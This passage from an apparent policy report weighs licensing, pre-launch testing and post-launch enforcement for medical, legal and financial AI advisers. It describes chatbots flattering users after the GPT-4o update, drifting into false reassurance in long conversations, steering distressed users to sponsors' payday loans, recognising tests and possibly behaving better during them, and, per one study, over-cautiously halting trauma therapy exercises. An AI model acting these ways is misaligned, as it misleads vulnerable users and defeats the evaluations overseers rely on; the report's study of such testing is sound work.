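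Farronato and colleagues warn that customer ratings may miss dangers the customer can't see, and that their data may not capture rare, serious mistakes. Both limits matter more for advice, because users often can't tell when it was bad. The study is therefore better evidence that people ignore licences than that licences don't improve quality.

Nurse practitioners offer a closer comparison with AI advisers, because states differ in how much they allow nurse practitioners to do without a doctor. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that tighter restrictions raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3–16%, but found no evidence that they improved quality or safety. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, their wages were higher and doctors' wages were lower, so doctors had a financial reason to support the restrictions.

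In emergency departments, the restrictions look more sensible. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, used near-random variation in whether patients at American veterans' hospitals saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and had worse results. In the 2022 version, which covered 1.1 million cases at 44 sites, preventable hospital admissions within 30 days were 20% higher with nurse practitioners and the cost of emergency care was 7% higher, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*.

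Healthy children and emergency patients need different levels of skill, so these two results are compatible. But *The Productivity of Professions* reports that even in the emergency departments, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner does better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time, so a professional title is a crude guide to quality. Regulators can't easily measure every nurse's results, but they can test every chatbot on the same thousand cases, so they have less excuse for excluding a whole category.

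### When licensing saved lives

Early midwife licensing is the best evidence that an entry control can protect the public. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states began to require midwives to hold a licence. Most women gave birth at home with one attendant, so the outcome depended unusually closely on the attendant's skill. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared states before and after they adopted these laws and found that licensing cut maternal deaths by 7–8%. About 700 mothers died per 100,000 births early in the century, so this would have saved roughly 50 of them.

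States might have adopted the licensing laws just as handwashing was becoming more common. To check, the researchers looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. The laws did not explain changes in those deaths.

Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, the leading cause of maternal death. But studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors overused forceps and carried infections from other patients. Although the doctors were wrong about who posed the greater danger, they were right that licensing midwives would help, so their campaign could save lives while also serving their own interests.

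Clay, Miller and colleagues report a similar result for doctors in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*. When weak medical schools closed in the early twentieth century, nearby counties ended up with 4% fewer doctors per person. Infant deaths still fell by 8% and other deaths by 4%, perhaps because the closed schools would have trained doctors badly.

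In both cases the worst providers were bad enough to kill people, and removing or training them was worth some loss of supply. For AI advisers, the result would depend on whether the services a licence excluded were much worse than those that remained.

### The cost of going first

When a product is new, the regulator may also not yet know what evidence to ask for. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined the approval of high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waited 34% longer than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. Technical novelty explained little of the delay. The delay came mostly from uncertainty about which studies to run and how to judge them, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. When the FDA published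 formal guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%.

The first company therefore pays to work out a standard that its competitors can use. Small firms seem to avoid going first. The share of firms short of money was 25–52% lower among first entrants than among those that followed.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for particular types of device. After it moved some types from its highest risk class to the middle one, the number of new firms entering rose tenfold, while established device makers entered at four times the earlier rate. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly. After it moved other types from the middle class to the lowest, the prices of procedures using them fell by 25% and reports of harm also fell. Rogers suggests that manufacturers took more care because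 they had lost the legal protection that came with clearance. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which can't escape a big damages award by going bankrupt.

These were established devices, often with good safety records, so the study supports relaxing a control once a type of adviser has proved safe. It is much weaker evidence on whether to impose one at the start. For high-risk heart devices, Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, could not distinguish the amount of testing in the US from the ideal amount, and estimated that Europe would benefit from more testing.

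The routes open to an AI adviser differ greatly in time and cost. Rogers cites a 2010 survey for the average costs of the two American device routes. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports the European times from an industry survey whose respondents chose to take part.

| Route | Time | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) | 85 days for UpDoc; about ten months' delay on average in Rogers's account | $24 million on average in the 2010 survey |
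| FDA premarket approval | Much longer than a 510(k) | $75 million on average in the 2010 survey |
| EU device certificate | Median of 19–22 months | Clinical evaluation and the assessor's fees |
| English legal authorisation | About eight months for Garfield.Law | Insurance and named solicitors |
| SEC registration | Up to 45 days before the SEC must act | Compliance staff and records |
| Cicero's proposed licence | Up to 120 days, or 150 with ethical review | Insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and usually a medical director |

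UpDoc did no clinical testing, so it probably spent far less than $24 million. A company whose chatbot treats depression could not count on avoiding the cost of clinical testing, because there is no similar generative product to compare it with.

### Woebot's closure

Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, launched in 2017 and closed in June 2025. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression its "breakthrough" designation in 2021. The designation offers closer contact with reviewers but does not authorise a product.

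*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the FDA's requirements, which were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. The regulatory path was even less certain because the FDA had not yet published guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid FDA regulation.

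Her account fits Stern's findings well. Woebot was trying to go first, with limited money and before there was a standard to meet. The FDA's outside advisers met to discuss generative therapy devices about four months after the app closed. They wanted trials to use validated measures of depression and to report missed cases openly, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The agency's discussion paper on competency followed nine months later, and it was not formal guidance.

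But a founder's explanation for closing a business is only one account of what happened. Free general-purpose chatbots had become strong competitors by then, and nobody can tell whether a generative Woebot would have passed a fair test. By contrast, Joe Braidwood closed a similar start-up, Yara AI, because he had decided it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025). If Yara had stayed open, a check before launch might have been justified.

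### When competitors run the board

American law has one direct check on professions that use a licensing board against their competitors. In the 2000s, beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the businesses and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

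The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with breaking competition law. State bodies are normally immune from such charges, but in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this board was not. A board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not work in the occupation.

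If a medical board run by practising doctors orders a symptom chatbot to close, and no state official without a stake in the matter reviews the order, the board loses its immunity from competition law and the chatbot's deployer could sue. To win, the deployer would still have to prove that the order unreasonably restricted competition. The risk of a lawsuit should at least make the board write down its safety evidence before it orders a closure.

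The ruling leaves large gaps. It does not affect a ban that a legislature passes, such as Illinois's, even if therapists lobbied for it. State supreme courts are also immune when they make rules on legal practice, though a bar committee that enforces those rules may need supervision to be immune. The ruling also does not help when an agency of independent civil servants relies too heavily on advice from a few large AI companies.

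### New York and Utah

Critics of New York's S7263 accused its supporters of protecting lawyers. Nicastro (2026) did so in *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, after a Senate committee approved the original version. The state bar association's support for the bill made the accusation somewhat more plausible. But the sponsor argued that a company should be liable for conduct that would be illegal if a person did it, and that argument doesn't depend on protecting lawyers' incomes.

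The bill's two versions help separate these motives. The amended version's narrower ban on impersonation was enough to deal with the fake licence numbers the sponsor had complained about. Most of the benefit to lawyers came from the original's wider ban on substantive advice, which would also have harmed tenants the most. The original protected users better in one respect, by letting them sue over bad advice, but a law could give them that right without banning accurate advice.

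Unlike a licence, a ban also gives companies no way to qualify. Under the original bill or the Illinois therapy law, a company could run ten excellent trials and still have no licence to apply for. A profession worried mainly about safety should be willing to say what evidence would change its mind.

In medicine, the Cicero Institute argues that decisions on clinical AI should rest on safety data and not on "professional turf wars". The doctors on Utah's medical board who asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot may earn less if patients no longer need an appointment to renew a prescription. But their safety argument was still good, and the state's later review of the drug list supported it.

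The American Medical Association, the main doctors' lobby, is in a similar position when it argues against independent nurse practitioners. The AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* cites results from Chan and Chen, economists who used a strong research design. An official would be wrong to dismiss those results because doctors like them. It is better to check whether an interested party's evidence holds up and whether a narrower rule would deal with the same danger. Utah's proposal to require recent blood tests for some drugs while the rest of the pilot continued was one such rule.

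### Designs that resist capture

Putting outsiders on a board helps, but it matters who they are. Cicero's proposed board has nine members: four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. The clinicians can't outvote the other five. But all four experts could come from AI companies, and the act has no conflict-of-interest rule for members, although a state's general ethics law might apply. Either industry would find it harder to control a board that had three or four patient representatives and barred members from votes that would benefit their employers.

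Deadlines for reviewing new entrants stop incumbents from benefiting from delays. They make most sense for paperwork. In the European survey, steps other than technical assessment took up a substantial share of the wait. From 2028, European assessors will have to publish how long their certifications take. A missed deadline should not automatically open the market, although it can under Cicero's act. The regulator could instead refund the fee and pay an outside assessor to finish the review, which would penalise the regulator for the delay without exposing patients to an unexamined service.

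Fees that rise with a company's size are fair but won't achieve much alone. If a start-up must spend $3 million on evidence, cutting its application fee from $20,000 to $5,000 saves it only 0.5% of that amount. Cicero's act requires the state to set fees high enough to cover its costs, and doesn't require lower fees for small companies.

Shared tests would probably help small firms more, because they reduce the cost of the evidence itself. If a good set of tenancy cases costs $500,000 to write and mark, 50 start-ups could share it for $10,000 each. They would also know in advance what the regulator wants to find out, which seems to have shortened device reviews in Stern's study. The regulator should publish examples but keep the real questions secret and replace them often, so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Professionals and AI companies should be able to challenge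 questions, since whoever writes the test could make it needlessly hard or too easy.

### Can a rule that favours entry be captured?

Cicero's act would also require a two-thirds vote of the board for rules that restrict AI. In the act's summary, the board's vote governs any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. But the operative August text makes the board advisory and gives final authority to the director of the state licensing division.

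The act's text requires a two-thirds vote, or six of the nine members, only when the director wants to adopt a general rule or benchmark that materially restricts licensed AI services or creates a material new barrier to entry. For such a rule or benchmark, the director must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. Refusing a single company's application needs no vote. A state that copied the act after reading only the summary could easily misunderstand who decides what.

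A restriction needs the support of two-thirds of all voting members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. This would make it hard for doctors to use the board against AI, because the four clinicians would need two more votes. But any four members can block a restriction, so the four experts could do so alone. For ordinary decisions, a meeting needs five members, and three of them can carry a vote.

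This makes it much harder to correct the mistake of dropping a requirement than the mistake of keeping one. If the director drops a requirement for physician review and patients are then harmed, restoring it could take six votes, even though dropping it took none. The director would also need substantial evidence, and the companies would hold much of it. The governor can remove board members at any time, which could break a deadlock but also means that a company might only have to win over the governor.

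Other parts of the act would let a company choose a friendly regulator. A state would have to license a service that holds an unrestricted authorisation for similar work in another state, unless the other state's rules are materially less protective or another stated exception applies. A large company could concentrate its lobbying on one small state and then use that state's licence to obtain licences elsewhere.

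One provision of the act could favour a large incumbent over a new entrant. It allows an AI provider to prefer a pharmacy or specialist it has financial ties with if this offers patients an objective advantage, including convenience "through vertical integration". The provider must disclose the tie, and the state can audit its referrals for suspicious patterns. A company that owns both the chatbot and the pharmacy could meet the convenience test quite easily, while an independent pharmacy might never see those patients.

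A fairer process would require the same written evidence for loosening a rule as for tightening it, and let an ordinary majority decide both. If evidence is scarce but the possible harm is serious, the regulator could impose a temporary restriction that expires after six months unless the data support it. Doctors could then get a quick response to a real danger, but would need evidence to keep a competitor out for more than six months.

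## Which alignment failures can be found before launch?

An entry control reduces competition and access, so it is justified only if its tests find harmful services. Testers can find some failures in an afternoon, but others appear only after weeks of use or after an update. In the table, most factual mistakes are capability errors, and most other failures are alignment failures.

| Failure | Example | Best available test | Can a test before launch show it? |
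|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Gives an outdated deadline for answering an eviction notice | Questions whose answers experts have agreed | Yes |
| Unsafe answer to a single question | Gives dieting tips to someone who describes an eating disorder | A bank of risky questions in varied wording | Yes, for known dangers |
| Drift over a long conversation | Promises an anxious user, after ten kind replies, that nothing can go wrong | Simulated users and replays of real conversations | Partly |
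| Flattery and false reassurance | Tells a tenant who has stopped paying rent that she is right | The same case from a neutral user and from one who wants a particular answer | Yes, if the examiner looks for it |
| Advice tilted towards the deployer's revenue | Recommends a sponsor's expensive loan | Two options that differ in which one pays the deployer | Yes, with the deployer's real instructions |
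| Different behaviour during a test | Urges caution only in exams | Tests that closely imitate real use | Not reliably |
| Behaviour that arrives with an update | Starts agreeing with everyone after a change of model | The whole exam again before each release | Not at the first launch |

### Facts and single questions

Developers already test for well-known dangers, so some published tests have become too easy. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports four safety tests of the therapy app Ash and six general-purpose models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests.

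The other two tests still separated the models. Ash gave potentially harmful answers to 6.2% of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 18–52% for the general-purpose models. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Ash was also evasive, directly answering only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while three GPT-5 models answered all of them. An exam that counted only harmful answers would reward a chatbot for avoiding harmless questions.

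Simple questions can also expose poor reasoning if the examiner changes one fact at a time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a study in which a model's investment advice was about three times as sensitive to the client's stated risk tolerance as advice from professionals and laypeople. An examiner could detect this by keeping a client's age and savings the same and changing only her stated risk tolerance.

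### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent trials show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three.

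To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, an examiner needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. With 1,000 trials, she would have less than a 10% chance of seeing such a failure. A clinician who took five minutes to read each conversation would need 2,500 hours to read all 30,000.

An examiner who knows which kinds of conversation a failure occurs in needs far fewer trials. In a random sample of 600 real conversations with Ash, clinicians found that six (1%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If a chatbot mishandles only conversations like these, a failure rate of one in 10,000 across all conversations is one in 100 among the risky ones. About 300 realistic trials of risky conversations without a failure would rule out a rate that high.

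Without this targeting, a low failure rate can rest on very little evidence. Ash offered crisis resources in all six risky conversations, so Stamatis and colleagues put the rate of missed cases below 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But if Ash failed to offer crisis resources to 39% of users at risk, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all six right. A wider search of 20,000 conversations found three about self-injury in which Ash offered no crisis resources.

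The trials also have to differ from one another. An examiner who writes 100 scenarios and runs each 300 times has 30,000 trials. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 200 independent trials, so the bound is roughly 1.5%, not 0.01%.

Language models can mark the answers much faster than clinicians, but they miss some failures and raise false alarms. If the marker misses half of the failures, the examiner needs 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. The model that screened Ash's conversations wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 that had nothing to do with self-harm. At that rate, 30,000 clean trials would produce about 250 false alarms for people to check.

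### Drift over long conversations

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, had a language model play 50 patients, each of whom talked to three chatbots for up to 20 turns. When the patient's distress followed a planned path, the chatbots first crossed a safety boundary at turn 9.21 on average. The average fell to turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness in it. The most common breach was a promise of certainty, such as telling someone she would definitely be fine. An exam that stopped after two or three turns would have missed many of these breaches.

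A larger study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 types of simulated user. Each type combined a vulnerability, such as mania, with an aim, such as getting permission to do something risky. The chatbots' replies became more worrying as conversations went on, especially with users who had mania or psychosis.

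The chatbots' scores also varied widely. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Because Anthropic's own models had played the users and scored the replies, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an OpenAI model in both roles. Regulators should note that this change almost doubled its score, to 1.9, though that is still low. The researchers also told the simulated users to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

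*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots supplied their transcripts. The researchers gave each model part of a transcript and scored its next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

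In a replay, the user can't respond to the new model, so the replay can't show whether a better chatbot would have calmed the user down at the start. Giese (2026) points out in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that a major update may therefore require new conversations with people. An examiner could combine simulated users, who can respond, with replays, which show how people in trouble actually write.

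The same replays also show why one overall safety score would mislead a regulator: a model can do badly on one measure and well on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4, but it flattered users least of all the models. Newer and larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

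### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Agreement is sometimes the right response, so an examiner has to judge what the chatbot is agreeing with rather than just count friendly replies. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 73–81% of open models' validating replies to delusional users counted as unsafe, compared with 28–38% of those to users who were only distressed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, even though its staff had already discussed that risk. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked useful on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training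 signal, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly covered malicious users, but also included high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. They did not stop the launch.
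- A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

None of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good results, and it launched.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late that night as a quick fix, then began restoring the older version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

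An outside examiner who repeated OpenAI's tests would have approved the update, but one with a good flattery test would probably have caught the problem. The change was obvious to users within a weekend, and researchers had been measuring flattery in language models for years. An independent examiner would also have had less reason to let the update's popularity outweigh the testers' doubts.

But the examiner would have needed to see the update. OpenAI thought it was fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A control that covered only new products would have missed it, as would one that let the company decide which updates were significant. Most of the existing controls in medicine, mental health, law and finance would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a review as long as UpDoc's 85 days would often have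 lasted until the next update was ready. An automated flattery test that ran overnight would have been much more practical.

An update may share a fault with the previous version, so comparing the two would not be enough. When Moore and colleagues later replayed their harmful conversations to GPT-4o, 35.5% of its replies were still sycophantic.

### When caution harms treatment

Examiners can also reward the wrong behaviour. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma. In this treatment, the patient describes the event in detail and, with a therapist's guidance, stays with the distress until it becomes easier to bear.

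All four models acknowledged the patient's feelings well, scoring about 0.91–1.00 out of 1. But in the most severe scenarios, three scored only 0.22–0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. When the treatment called for the patient to continue the exercise, they calmed her, offered false reassurance or referred her to crisis hotlines. In separate exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, where patients learn to question distorted thoughts, one model completed 92% of the ordinary tasks but only 71% when the researchers made the cases more severe.

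Suhas and colleagues blame safety training. That is plausible, because developers train models to do these things, although some models may be bad at following a demanding protocol. Language models marked the answers, and no patients took part. Still, a safety exam that gave credit for every mention of a crisis hotline would favour a chatbot that can't deliver its advertised treatment.

When someone is using a chatbot alone at home, the chatbot may well be right to stop the exercise and calm her down. The pass mark therefore has to depend on what the service offers and who supervises it. The FDA's proposed benchmarks already penalise excessive caution, but an exam for a therapy chatbot would also need to check whether it follows the treatment.

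### Advice that pays the deployer

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, instructed 23 models to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require them to. Each model had to recommend one of two similar flights, and the sponsor's flight cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

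In a test closer to financial advice, the user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders. GPT-5.1 recommended a harmful loan 71% of the time. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Just Ask for a Table*. Two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 958 out of 1,000. They searched for lenders' names and related phrases, which could also count a warning against the loan, but a manual check suggested that this was rare.

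The SEC's case against Charles Schwab over a conflict of interest took years to settle. An examiner could test in a day whether a chatbot has a similar conflict, favouring products that pay its deployer a commission. The examiner would run the chatbot with the deployer's real instructions, offer it two products, and then switch which one pays the commission. If the recommendation changes with the commission, the chatbot fails. The deployer would have to hand over its instructions for the test. Because it could change them the next day, the regulator would also need to require notice of changes.

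In the first attempt at such a test by Maier and colleagues, the marking model had too little space to finish its answers. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%. A regulator should publish its marking method so that companies and consumer groups can find mistakes like this.

A deployer's instructions can also make a chatbot less safe by accident. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) found that ChatGPT without special instructions was often safer than models instructed to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method.

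### Models that recognise a test

An exam is less useful if the chatbot behaves better during it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

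This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked to, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced the idea of a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open models that found small effects at most.

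Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often stated that it was in a test, so the company didn't trust its behaviour there to represent real situations. An exam for tenant advisers may have less of this problem, because ordinary questions about a lease look less like a test than a murder plot does.

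More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. All three rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. A new start-up has few real conversations to imitate, though, so it might need help from its model's developer or the regulator.

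### Updates and rented models

Developers sometimes find in their own tests that a newer model is worse. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with most of the problem by changing the instructions it gives the models in its own chatbot, claude.ai. A start-up that pays to use either model writes its own instructions, so its product could still have the regression.

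The difference can matter for other dangers too. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than without them. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Both findings support re-examining a deployer's product when its model changes.

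### Recalls of earlier medical AI

The FDA has reviewed medical AI before launch for decades, mostly tools that help professionals. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

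Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This suggests the review missed faults that soon showed up in use. Most of the devices came through that route, which doesn't require a prospective test on people.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. If 4% of validated devices were recalled, for example, about 10% of the others would be. The study adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but the two groups may differ in other ways, so it can't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Recall figures also don't count the bad devices that the review kept off the market or that companies didn't submit because of it. A device with no recall may still have a fault that nobody has noticed.

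### What a gate can add

Companies have little reason to pay for a demanding trial if customers can't tell which products have passed one. Requiring a pass before sale would give them a much stronger reason. Limbic, which joined the FDA's TEMPO pilot with an AI therapy service that people use by phone, had already published a trial of the kind an entry control could require. In the trial, as Giese describes it, 227 people each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or the same model inside Limbic's safety and treatment software. Clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led the session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

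The trial used four underlying models, whose quality varied when they worked alone but was much more similar inside Limbic's software. This is useful evidence about what might happen when a supplier replaces a model. The trial covered single sessions with volunteers who did not report a risk of harming themselves, so it doesn't show that patients recover. The public record doesn't show what evidence the FDA relied on, and Limbic may have wanted the trial for other reasons. But few start-ups would pay for a study like this if their competitors could launch without one.

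An entry test can also stop plainly unfit products without 30,000 trials. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in ten, 30 independent trials have a 96% chance of exposing it. An examiner would have needed only a handful of conversations to find the models that sent people in financial trouble to payday lenders, and could also quickly reject a crisis service built on a model that discourages harm only 5% of the time. These tests are cheap enough for a regulator to run even on small services, and to repeat whenever the model changes.

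## What does enforcement after launch catch, and how soon?

Most AI advisers reach the public without passing any test, and some that pass one will still harm people. Enforcement after launch has so far worked best against false advertising, which officials can prove largely from a company's own website and records. It has been slower against bad advice, and the cases that reach court mostly involve deaths, delusions or medical emergencies.

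### Penalties for false claims

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, charged the company with deceiving customers. The agency needed to show that DoNotPay had claimed to match a human lawyer without evidence, and did not need to find anyone who had lost a case. According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a lawyer's, and had hired no attorneys to check them. DoNotPay also claimed that one tool could find legal violations on a small business's website from the owner's email address alone. The tool never analysed the website, according to passages from the FTC's complaint in Techdirt.

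The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Someone who relied on a bad document in 2021 therefore waited at least three years for a warning. The order also stops DoNotPay from claiming to perform like a real lawyer unless it has evidence, but it can keep selling much the same advice if it drops the claim. An examiner who had asked for test results before launch would have found out then that DoNotPay had hardly any.

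In finance, too, the SEC settled with two investment advisers in March 2024 over false claims about their AI. Delphia paid $225,000 for falsely claiming, starting in 2019, that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments. SEC examiners raised the problem in 2021, but some of the claims continued until 2023. Global Predictions, which makes PortfolioPilot, paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings, and neither case depended on whether the advice was bad.

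In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Subpoenas can give the agency internal test results and complaints that users never see. No known charges had followed by early December.

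### Boards and private lawsuits

A professional board can also act before anyone is hurt, as in Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies. The law firm Cooley thinks such cases are fairly easy to prove, because claiming a licence may be enough to break the law. It warns that a disclaimer could be used as evidence that the company knew the law. But a company that loses such a case may have to remove only the false title.

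In a private lawsuit, the user or a relative has to prove that the company's product or carelessness caused the harm. Causation is usually the hardest part to prove, because a person in crisis might have come to harm anyway. Companies have also argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The judge in an early case against Character.AI rejected that defence at a preliminary stage and let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Hilbert describes another approach, in which courts treat harmful features as design choices. The law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts does not cover such choices.

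Several people have accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, say that ChatGPT recommended drugs and doses to him. They also allege defective design, negligence and failure to warn (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). OpenAI says the version he used is no longer available (ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*). California law bars the company from arguing in its defence that the chatbot acted on its own (Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026), but it can still dispute that the advice caused his death.

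Two similar lawsuits followed in October 2026. In one, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, and that a crisis followed (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In the other, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If courts accept that such advice is unlicensed practice, the rule would apply even when the advice is good.

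| Case | When the conduct or harm occurred | When enforcement began | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" | 2021–2023 | FTC charges, September 2024 | $193,000 and limits on advertising, January 2025 |
| Delphia's claims about its AI | 2019–2023 | SEC examination, 2021 | $225,000, March 2024 |
| Teenager's suicide, Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | Agreement to settle, January 2026; terms undisclosed |
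| Adam Raine's suicide, ChatGPT | April 2025 | August 2025 | No judgment |
| Sam Nelson's overdose, ChatGPT | May 2025 | May 2026 | No judgment |
| Scott Winters's delayed treatment, ChatGPT | 2025 | July 2026 | No judgment |
| Austin Gordon's suicide, ChatGPT | November 2025 | January 2026 | No judgment |
| Epilepsy death, ChatGPT | 2026 | October 2026 | No judgment |
| Florida against OpenAI | From 2022 | June 2026 | No judgment |
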